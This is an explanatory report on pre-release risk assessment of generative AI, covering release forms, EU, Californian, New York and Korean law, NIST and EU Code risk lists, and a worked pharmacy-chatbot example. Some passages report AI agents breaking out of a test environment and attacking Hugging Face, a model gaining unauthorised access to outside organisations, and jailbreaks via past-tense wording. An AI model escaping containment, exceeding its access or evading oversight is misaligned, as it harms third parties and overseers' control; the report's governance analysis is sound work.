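# Risk assessment of generative AI before release: contents, outside assessors and the power to withhold

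## What a risk assessment before release is, and who makes it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code using patterns learned from very large collections of data. A pre-market risk assessment is a documented examination, finished before release, of the harms the software could cause, how likely and severe they are, and what the company responsible has done about them.

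An online pharmacy might plan to launch a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their medicines, using AI it buys from another company. Before the launch, someone has to decide what to examine, which could be only the answers about doses or also what happens when a customer in distress asks how many tablets are fatal. Someone also has to decide who should do the examining, since the pharmacy knows its customers and the supplier knows the AI. They must also decide what to do if a serious risk remains after the assessment, when the pharmacy may well have already announced a launch date.

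### The basic terms

The company that trained the AI is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The pharmacy is the deployer because it uses the product. In this case the pharmacy trained nothing, but a company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

A model is the trained network. A system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The distinction matters because a supplier that tests only the model learns little about what happens once a pharmacy connects it to prescription records.

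A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the chatbot stating a wrong dose. The risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and therefore on how often the chatbot errs, how many customers would act on the error and what the dose would do to them. A safeguard makes the harm less likely or less severe. The pharmacy might block any dose not in the official leaflet, or pass such questions to a pharmacist. Some risk, called the residual risk, will remain because the filter will miss certain phrasings and the pharmacist is unavailable at night. Sherman and Eisenberg (2023), who proposed a standard assessment document in *AI Risk Profiles*, stressed that readers should not confuse reducing a risk with eliminating it, since outsiders can seldom tell how well a safeguard works.

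### Four forms of release

Companies release AI in four forms, which differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps.

| Form | Who can use the system | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | Change it, restrict it or switch it off |
| Limited access | Invited testers or vetted customers | Watch how a known group uses it, close accounts, withdraw it |
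| General access | Anyone, through a website, an app or a programming interface | Watch use in bulk, correct it for everyone at once, withdraw it |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Offer a corrected version and hope that people install it |

Internal use belongs on the list because it can also cause harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a coding assistant for a company's own engineers that could insert subtle weaknesses into their code. They suggested testing such systems before staff start using them.

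Publishing a model's weights differs from the other forms of release because the developer cannot fully undo it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without asking the developer. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a real barrier to casual abusers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts how quickly weights can spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had made them public on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

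A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer also can't see who uses it or for what. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own data, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards by accident. The framework therefore advises developers to set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions more conservatively for published weights than for systems they host themselves. The advice is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes models openly itself.

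Tse and colleagues also note that openness lets outsiders audit the model and lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises. They add that running and modifying the largest models takes a good deal of computing power and skill, so most of the danger comes from well-resourced abusers. Still, a developer cannot reverse its decision once it has published the weights, so an assessment matters more here than for any other form of release. Yet in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one satisfied all four of the evaluation approaches they propose for such models. Most satisfied none.

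### Why generative AI is hard to assess in advance

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test one exhaustively across all the tasks it might do well. Knowing the task is often not enough to tell whether a use is harmful. The same skill can be used to write a company newsletter or propaganda, and the developer cannot distinguish the two uses during training. Sherman and Eisenberg therefore ask assessors to consider bad outcomes from any use of a system, including uses its developer never intended. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on such a model can test more easily than the developer, because it can limit the chatbot to medicines and test that use thoroughly, although customers can still type whatever they like.

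A model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, and small changes of wording can greatly change its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who got past a model's trained refusals by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A clean test result is therefore good evidence about the wordings tested, but weaker evidence about others.

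After release, deployers fine-tune the system, developers update it, and both connect it to search engines and other software. Sometimes people also discover new abilities in a system that hasn't changed. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper on catastrophic failures, argues that a system may gain tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

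The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice or confirming false beliefs, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A pharmacy that fine-tuned its chatbot to be friendlier could undo part of its supplier's safety work and be unable to tell from the scores.

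Companies build products on each other's models. A handful of models are used in products across healthcare, finance and education, so a flaw in one model can appear in every product built on it. A complete assessment needs information from both the developer and the company that deploys the model. The developer knows what data went into training and which problems its own tests found, but often doesn't share this. The deployer knows the users and the setting.

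### Where the idea comes from

Older industries offer two patterns. In one, a public authority must consent before a product reaches the public. Anderljung and colleagues cite medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing, along with air travel, power generation and banking. In the other, an organisation must study the consequences of what it plans to do and write them down, but nobody necessarily has the power to stop it. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to publish the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it, but they may approve it whatever those effects are. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to carry out a written assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. By 2018 researchers had proposed algorithmic impact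 assessments, which applied the written study to automated decisions. Sherman and Eisenberg wanted to include these assessments in their own document.

For generative AI, the idea took shape within a few months of 2023. In May, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes noted that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars rely on tools for assessing new products. They called for equivalent tools for AI and wanted developers to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them harmfully. Developers would use the results in a deployment risk assessment to decide whether release is safe and with which safeguards. They suggested that developers share this assessment before release, with their reasons for thinking the release safe, so that others could criticise it. They conceded that testing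 would miss some risks and that people might trust the tests too much.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues went further towards the first pattern. They proposed that a developer should not deploy a model if it cannot reduce the model's severe risks with sufficiently high confidence. They also discussed government licences for the highest-risk models, a form of prior approval that people still disagree about.

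In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised internal and external security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of it. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), does not include any test result that would stop a release. Eight more companies made the same promise in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fist (2023), at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that an accompanying document limited the July promises to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which excluded everything already on the market.

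Both papers were also about catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme" risks to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A pharmacy can use their method, but it needs a much lower threshold for serious harm. Some of these practices have since become legal duties, though in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

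### Who does the work, and in what order

The developer and the deployer do most of the work. Shevlane and colleagues see no substitute for the developer's own testing, because its researchers know the model's design and have deeper access than any outsider. But the developer also has reasons to overlook problems. Sherman and Eisenberg wrote their sample assessments independently, using public information. They thought this avoided some biases, such as leaving out facts that would embarrass the developer, but they could not see what the developer had not published. A third-party assessor, meaning a person or body with no stake in the release, can examine that unpublished information if the developer grants access.

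Published schemes divide the process differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses four components, and Tse and colleagues use six stages. In practice, the work involves eight steps.

1. Define the system. The pharmacy writes down which version of the model it uses, what the chatbot can see and do, who will use it and in which form it will release it. A chatbot that can order repeat prescriptions needs a different assessment from one that only talks.

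2. List the harms, including those from uses nobody intended. Sherman and Eisenberg sort them into nine categories, among them privacy, security, bias, misuse and poor performance.

3. Test. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without its tools and filters. This takes time: Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, offer the six months that OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4 before release as a rough benchmark for a powerful model.

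4. Add safeguards, then test again. Ee and colleagues urge developers to begin much earlier, for instance by selecting the training data with more care, because training a finished model to refuse may only make unsafe behaviour rarer.

5. Judge what remains. The company compares the residual risk with an acceptance criterion, a rule it set in advance about how much risk is compatible with release. A company that writes the rule after seeing the results can always pass.

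6. Have someone else check it. For an outside check to be worth much, Ee and colleagues argue, the assessor needs sufficient access to the system, independence from the developer, relevant expertise, and enough time, money and computing power.

7. Decide. Anderljung and colleagues describe four outcomes. A developer may release without special restrictions, release under close monitoring because the findings are uncertain, release only with strong safeguards against the dangerous uses, or withhold the model, guard it against theft and consider deleting it. A developer that goes ahead usually publishes its results in a system card, also known as a model card, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes as the main vehicle for such disclosure.

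8. Watch the system after release. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update. Ee and colleagues want developers to have a plan ready for incidents, up to and including taking the model out of service.

The steps don't always follow the listed order. If the system fails a test, the company goes back to its safeguards, and if the company adds a new tool, it starts again from the beginning. Shevlane and colleagues also expect release to be gradual, with a small group using the system first and more people gaining access as evidence of its safety builds up. The pharmacy could open its chatbot to two hundred customers for a month, with a pharmacist reading every conversation, and count what it learns as part of the assessment. A developer can't release a model gradually if it publishes the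 weights on the first day.

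## Which laws require an assessment before release

A developer's legal duties depend on how much computing power it used to train the model, how much it earns, where it offers the model and what people will use the model for. The laws measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but has to test the model to learn what it can do.

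Suppose the company that supplies the pharmacy's model trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $800 million a year and sells in Europe, the United States and South Korea. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act all apply to the company, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. If the company had used a tenth as much computation, only the EU would count its model among the most advanced.

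Such laws can impose four duties on developers: to assess a model's risks, to tell the public about them, to reduce them, and to hold the model back while a serious risk remains. A developer could meet the first two by finding that its model helps people build weapons and publishing that finding, even if it released the model the same day. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks, while California and New York mainly require them to publish information about risks. None of the three has a general ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous, although New York's legislature passed a bill containing one in 2025.

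### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is established (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

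The first deadline can fall long before release. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has a model to test. It can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

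Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers. The article gives no date for the evaluation, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) advises that it must come before the model first goes on the market. That fits the article's wording, which includes risks arising from a model's development.

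Developers have to publish very little of this. Article 53, also in the European Commission's text, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, so the pharmacy should learn of its limits this way. The only document they must publish is a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model's weights under an open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

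### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what the written assessment should look like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of that detail. Signing it is voluntary. Under Article 55, a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The duties are the same, but a signatory knows in advance what evidence the Commission expects.

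The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's list, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed just the chapter on safety and security, which is the only one of the three that deals with systemic risk. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

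Under that chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the risks examined, the test results, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for releasing it. The signatory must send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The Code also has a list of risks to examine, a step for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable and a rule on external evaluators.

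The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so a developer can release the model without waiting for a reply. The Commission can act after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to the model, impose fines, and require developers to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developers' duties took effect a year earlier.

Article 101, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the main rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It must consider commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

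### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for systems with sensitive uses, and these rules apply regardless of computing power. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists recruitment screening, credit scoring, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure as examples. A second group is AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, machinery and cars.

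The provider of such a system must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. A provider may not sell a system that hasn't passed, which is the closest the Act comes to a duty not to release. The providers of most stand-alone systems carry out the check themselves, so a system can pass without a public authority having examined it.

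These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, a year later than before, according to FEDIL. The pharmacy's chatbot could be in the second group if it counts as a medical device. A provider that breaks these duties faces the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a copy of the Act's penalty rules.

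### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have additional obligations. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which Davis Wright Tremaine summarise as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A single death from a dose recommended by a chatbot would fall far below that threshold.

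Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the report covers basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

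A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and update it at least once a year. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of these risks, so part of the law applies before a model reaches any customer.

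SB 53 requires assessment and risk reduction mostly through a framework that each large developer writes for itself, and it leaves the content largely to the developer. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the developer must "write, implement, and comply with" this framework. If the framework commits it to testing every model for help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaches state law. A developer that promises little has few commitments it could breach, although critics can read the framework and point this out. The law sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

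Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can seek it. For a company with $800 million in annual revenue, that is 0.125% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum would be 3%.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul removed both the prohibition and the spending threshold in negotiations, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopaedia article on the law. Hochul signed the bill in December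 2025 and the amendment containing the final text on 27 March 2026.

The deleted clause would have made the release itself unlawful, even if the developer had openly described the risk. It would also have left courts to decide when a risk was unreasonable, which the final law doesn't require them to do. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. New York also uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. A company that has prepared properly for California's law has already done most of what New York requires.

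New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. These are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office can also make rules, so the duties may become more detailed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

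The maximum fines also fell. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that the original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* gives the final limits as $1 million and $3 million. Lawmakers also considered compulsory outside audits, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither state's final law requires them.

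Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The White House has issued an order intended to limit state AI laws, partly through Justice Department lawsuits, so developers should check that both state laws are still in force before relying on this description.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law has applied since 22 January 2026. Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP count as "high-performance", and their operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report on how they do so. "High-impact" systems are those used in listed areas such as student assessment and decisions about public services. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), operators must "make efforts" to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product.

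Only the second duty explicitly has to be met before release, and as worded, a company that tried to make an assessment and failed might still comply. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government won't impose fines until 22 January 2027, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. But the ministry can already order corrections or suspend a service it considers a threat to safety, and for most companies a suspension would cost far more than the fine. China's rules go further by requiring many public chatbots to be registered with the authorities before launch.

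### Compliance and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Before these duties applied, developers sometimes released a model without its documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, which became law later, a late report would be a violation if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if the developer did not call it a frontier model.

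The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. SB 53 has most of its force in holding companies to their own rules, as in this dispute, but the companies choose the wording of those rules.

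California's largest case so far began in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face. The state sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. Its title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so that requirement would have had little effect here. The framework's provisions on internal use are more relevant.

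Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, relays a Euronews report in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, but Article 55 includes risks that stem from development.

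These questions followed a broader round of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Office gained its powers. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

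A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less certain that the AI Office could build the case for a recall quickly, because the unit evaluating models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### The laws compared

| | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
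|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Providers of systems for listed uses or in regulated products | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds as California | Operators of systems of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or in high-impact uses |
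| What to assess | Systemic risks at EU level | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Catastrophic risks, following the developer's own framework | As in California | Risks over the system's life; effects on fundamental rights in high-impact uses |
| By what moment | Before the model goes on the market; notice within two weeks of the threshold | Before the system goes on the market | Report published before deployment | As in California | Rights assessment before use in a product |
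| Who receives the document | AI Office | National authorities, on request | The public; summaries on internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; summaries on internal use go to the new state office | The science ministry, for high-performance systems |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won, from January 2027 |
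| Main duties | Assess and reduce risk | Assess, reduce risk, and don't release without passing | Publish, and follow the published framework | As in California | Reduce risk; make efforts to assess |

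## Defining the system and listing the possible harms

An assessor needs a written description of the system before listing the harms it could cause. If the description of a pharmacy's chatbot doesn't mention that it can open prescription records, for example, the assessor may not think to ask whether the chatbot could show one customer's prescriptions to another.

### What the description contains

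The description should be exact enough for a stranger to tell whether the system on sale is still the one the company assessed. The pharmacy's might look like this:

| What to record | The pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's version number, and whether the supplier can change the model without notice |
| Instructions | The full text telling the model to discuss only medicines and to pass emergencies to a person |
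| Tools and data | Reads official leaflets and prescription records; can't place orders |
| Users | Adult customers and carers; some teenagers on a parent's account |
| Languages | English and Polish, though customers can type in any language |
| Form of release | Two hundred invited customers for a month, then everyone with an account |
| Foreseeable misuse | Looking up someone else's medicines; asking how many tablets are fatal |

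The teenagers belong in the table even though the pharmacy didn't build the chatbot for them, because it can expect them to turn up.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice put similar details in their Model Reports. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask for the model's abilities and tendencies, the uses the developer expects, the differences between versions, the topics the model should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything). Their chapter covers models rather than finished systems, but they also want developers to consider the software that others will foreseeably build around the model, since it can change how well the safeguards work.

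### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a new kind of use, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. The developer must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning.

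If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access.

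The pharmacy can write a shorter list of triggers. It might reassess when the supplier replaces the model, the chatbot gains permission to order medicines, the pharmacy adds a language, or a pharmacist catches a dangerous answer before a customer acts on it.

### Two lists of harms

An assessor can start from a published list of harms. One of the best known is the Generative AI Profile in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

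The Code has only four risks that every signatory must examine:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

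The Code also has a longer set of examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks. Here is how NIST's twelve compare:

| NIST's risk | What it covers | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about weapons | Compulsory |
| Confabulation | False content in a confident tone, often called hallucination | A tendency that can give rise to risks |
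| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, radicalising material, encouragement of self-harm | Example to consider |
| Data privacy | Leaking or inferring personal information | Example to consider |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Example to consider |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, overly uniform output | Discrimination is an example to consider |
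| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, needless distrust, treating the system as human, emotional entanglement | No direct entry; public mental health is an example to consider |
| Information integrity | False or misleading information at scale | Partly compulsory, as harmful manipulation |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the AI itself | Easier hacking is compulsory, as cyber offence |
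| Intellectual property | Copying protected work, exposing trade secrets | No entry in the safety chapter; the Code has a separate copyright chapter |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | Example to consider |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models or software from suppliers | No direct entry |

NIST's list is more useful to the pharmacy than the Code's four compulsory risks, which suit the company that trained the model. NIST's list covers a wrong dose as confabulation, and a wrong dose given only to Polish speakers also counts as a disparity between languages. The Code's four risks include neither.

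NIST's list of risks has no entry for loss of control because NIST included only risks for which evidence existed in July 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The incidents of July 2026, described below, justify adding one. NIST also cited studies in which chatbots gave would-be makers of biological weapons minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. Those studies tested the models of the time, so an assessor should keep the category and test new models for it.

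The list may also shrink. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Profile's parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and a revision is in progress. Similar edits to the Profile would affect at least three of its twelve risks, so assessors should note which edition they used.

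NIST covers emotional dependence in a single sentence about "emotional entanglement", and the Code doesn't mention it. A company that sells a companion chatbot would have to write this part of its list of harms itself.

Harm to people who never use the product is easier to overlook. Both lists include some of these harms, such as harm to the person shown in a fake sexual image. But they sort harms by type rather than by victim, so an assessor could work through every entry without thinking of a customer's child or former husband.

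### How the Code finds other risks

Beyond the four compulsory risks, a developer must list other risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on research, incident databases, experience with similar models and warnings from the AI Office, and it may interview experts or people the model could affect. It then examines where each risk might come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities (such as evading human oversight), 10 tendencies and 13 features of the model's design or surroundings as possible sources.

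A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. Suppose a model gives worse medical advice in Romanian than in English. Smaller, older models have the same flaw, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out of the assessment.

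Civil-society groups objected to this reading while the Code was still a draft. Early versions had treated violations of fundamental rights as a core systemic risk, but the third draft moved them to an optional list. The digital-rights group CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters replied that developers can't know every use of their models, so the companies that build on the models should be responsible for applications that infringe rights.

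That argument is fair for a recruitment tool that somebody else designs, but weaker when the bias comes from the training data, which the pharmacy has never seen. The final text is a compromise that requires developers to consider fundamental rights but lets them conclude that no systemic risk exists. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, another civil-society group, welcomed the text's definition of systemic risk as clearer and more comprehensive.

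### Turning a harm into a scenario

Nobody can test "data privacy" as such. The assessor needs a scenario, a short account of how the harm would come about. The Code requires scenarios for every systemic risk a developer identifies, but it leaves their number and detail to the developer. A usable scenario answers four questions:

- Who acts?
- What does the system contribute?
- What else must happen?
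- Who is hurt?

From the answers, testers learn whom to imitate, what to measure, where a safeguard could interrupt the events and how severe the harm would be. A template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists example scenarios alongside the unacceptable level of risk, the evaluations and the safeguards. This layout makes it easy to spot a harm that nobody has planned to test for.

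**A misuse scenario.** The pharmacy starts from "data privacy" and asks who would want a customer's records. One answer is a man in a custody dispute who wants to show that his former wife takes psychiatric medicines. He knows her name, date of birth and old address. The chatbot accepts these as proof of identity and lists her prescriptions, which harms her even though she has never used it. This works only if she is a customer, the chatbot can open records other than those of the person logged in, and nobody notices his repeated attempts.

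The pharmacy can now write a test. Testers who know the same three facts about an invented customer try to obtain any entry from her record, and the pharmacy counts how often they succeed. The pharmacy could also give the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's record, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The man would then need the customer's password, so the pharmacy would rewrite the scenario around shared and stolen accounts.

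**An ordinary-use scenario.** The pharmacy starts from "confabulation" and describes how a child could be hurt without anyone misusing the chatbot. A mother asks in Polish, at two in the morning, how much fever syrup to give her four-year-old. The chatbot gives the amount for a weaker syrup than the one in her cupboard. For the child to be hurt, she must also trust the answer without reading the label and repeat the dose through the night, while no pharmacist is on duty.

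To test this, the pharmacy asks the same dosing questions in Polish and English, phrased as a tired parent might phrase them, without the strength of the syrup. A pharmacist compares each answer with the leaflet. If the chatbot often guesses the strength, the pharmacy could make it ask for a photograph of the label or show the official dosing table instead of composing an answer. The pharmacy would then repeat the test, and do so again whenever the supplier changed the model.

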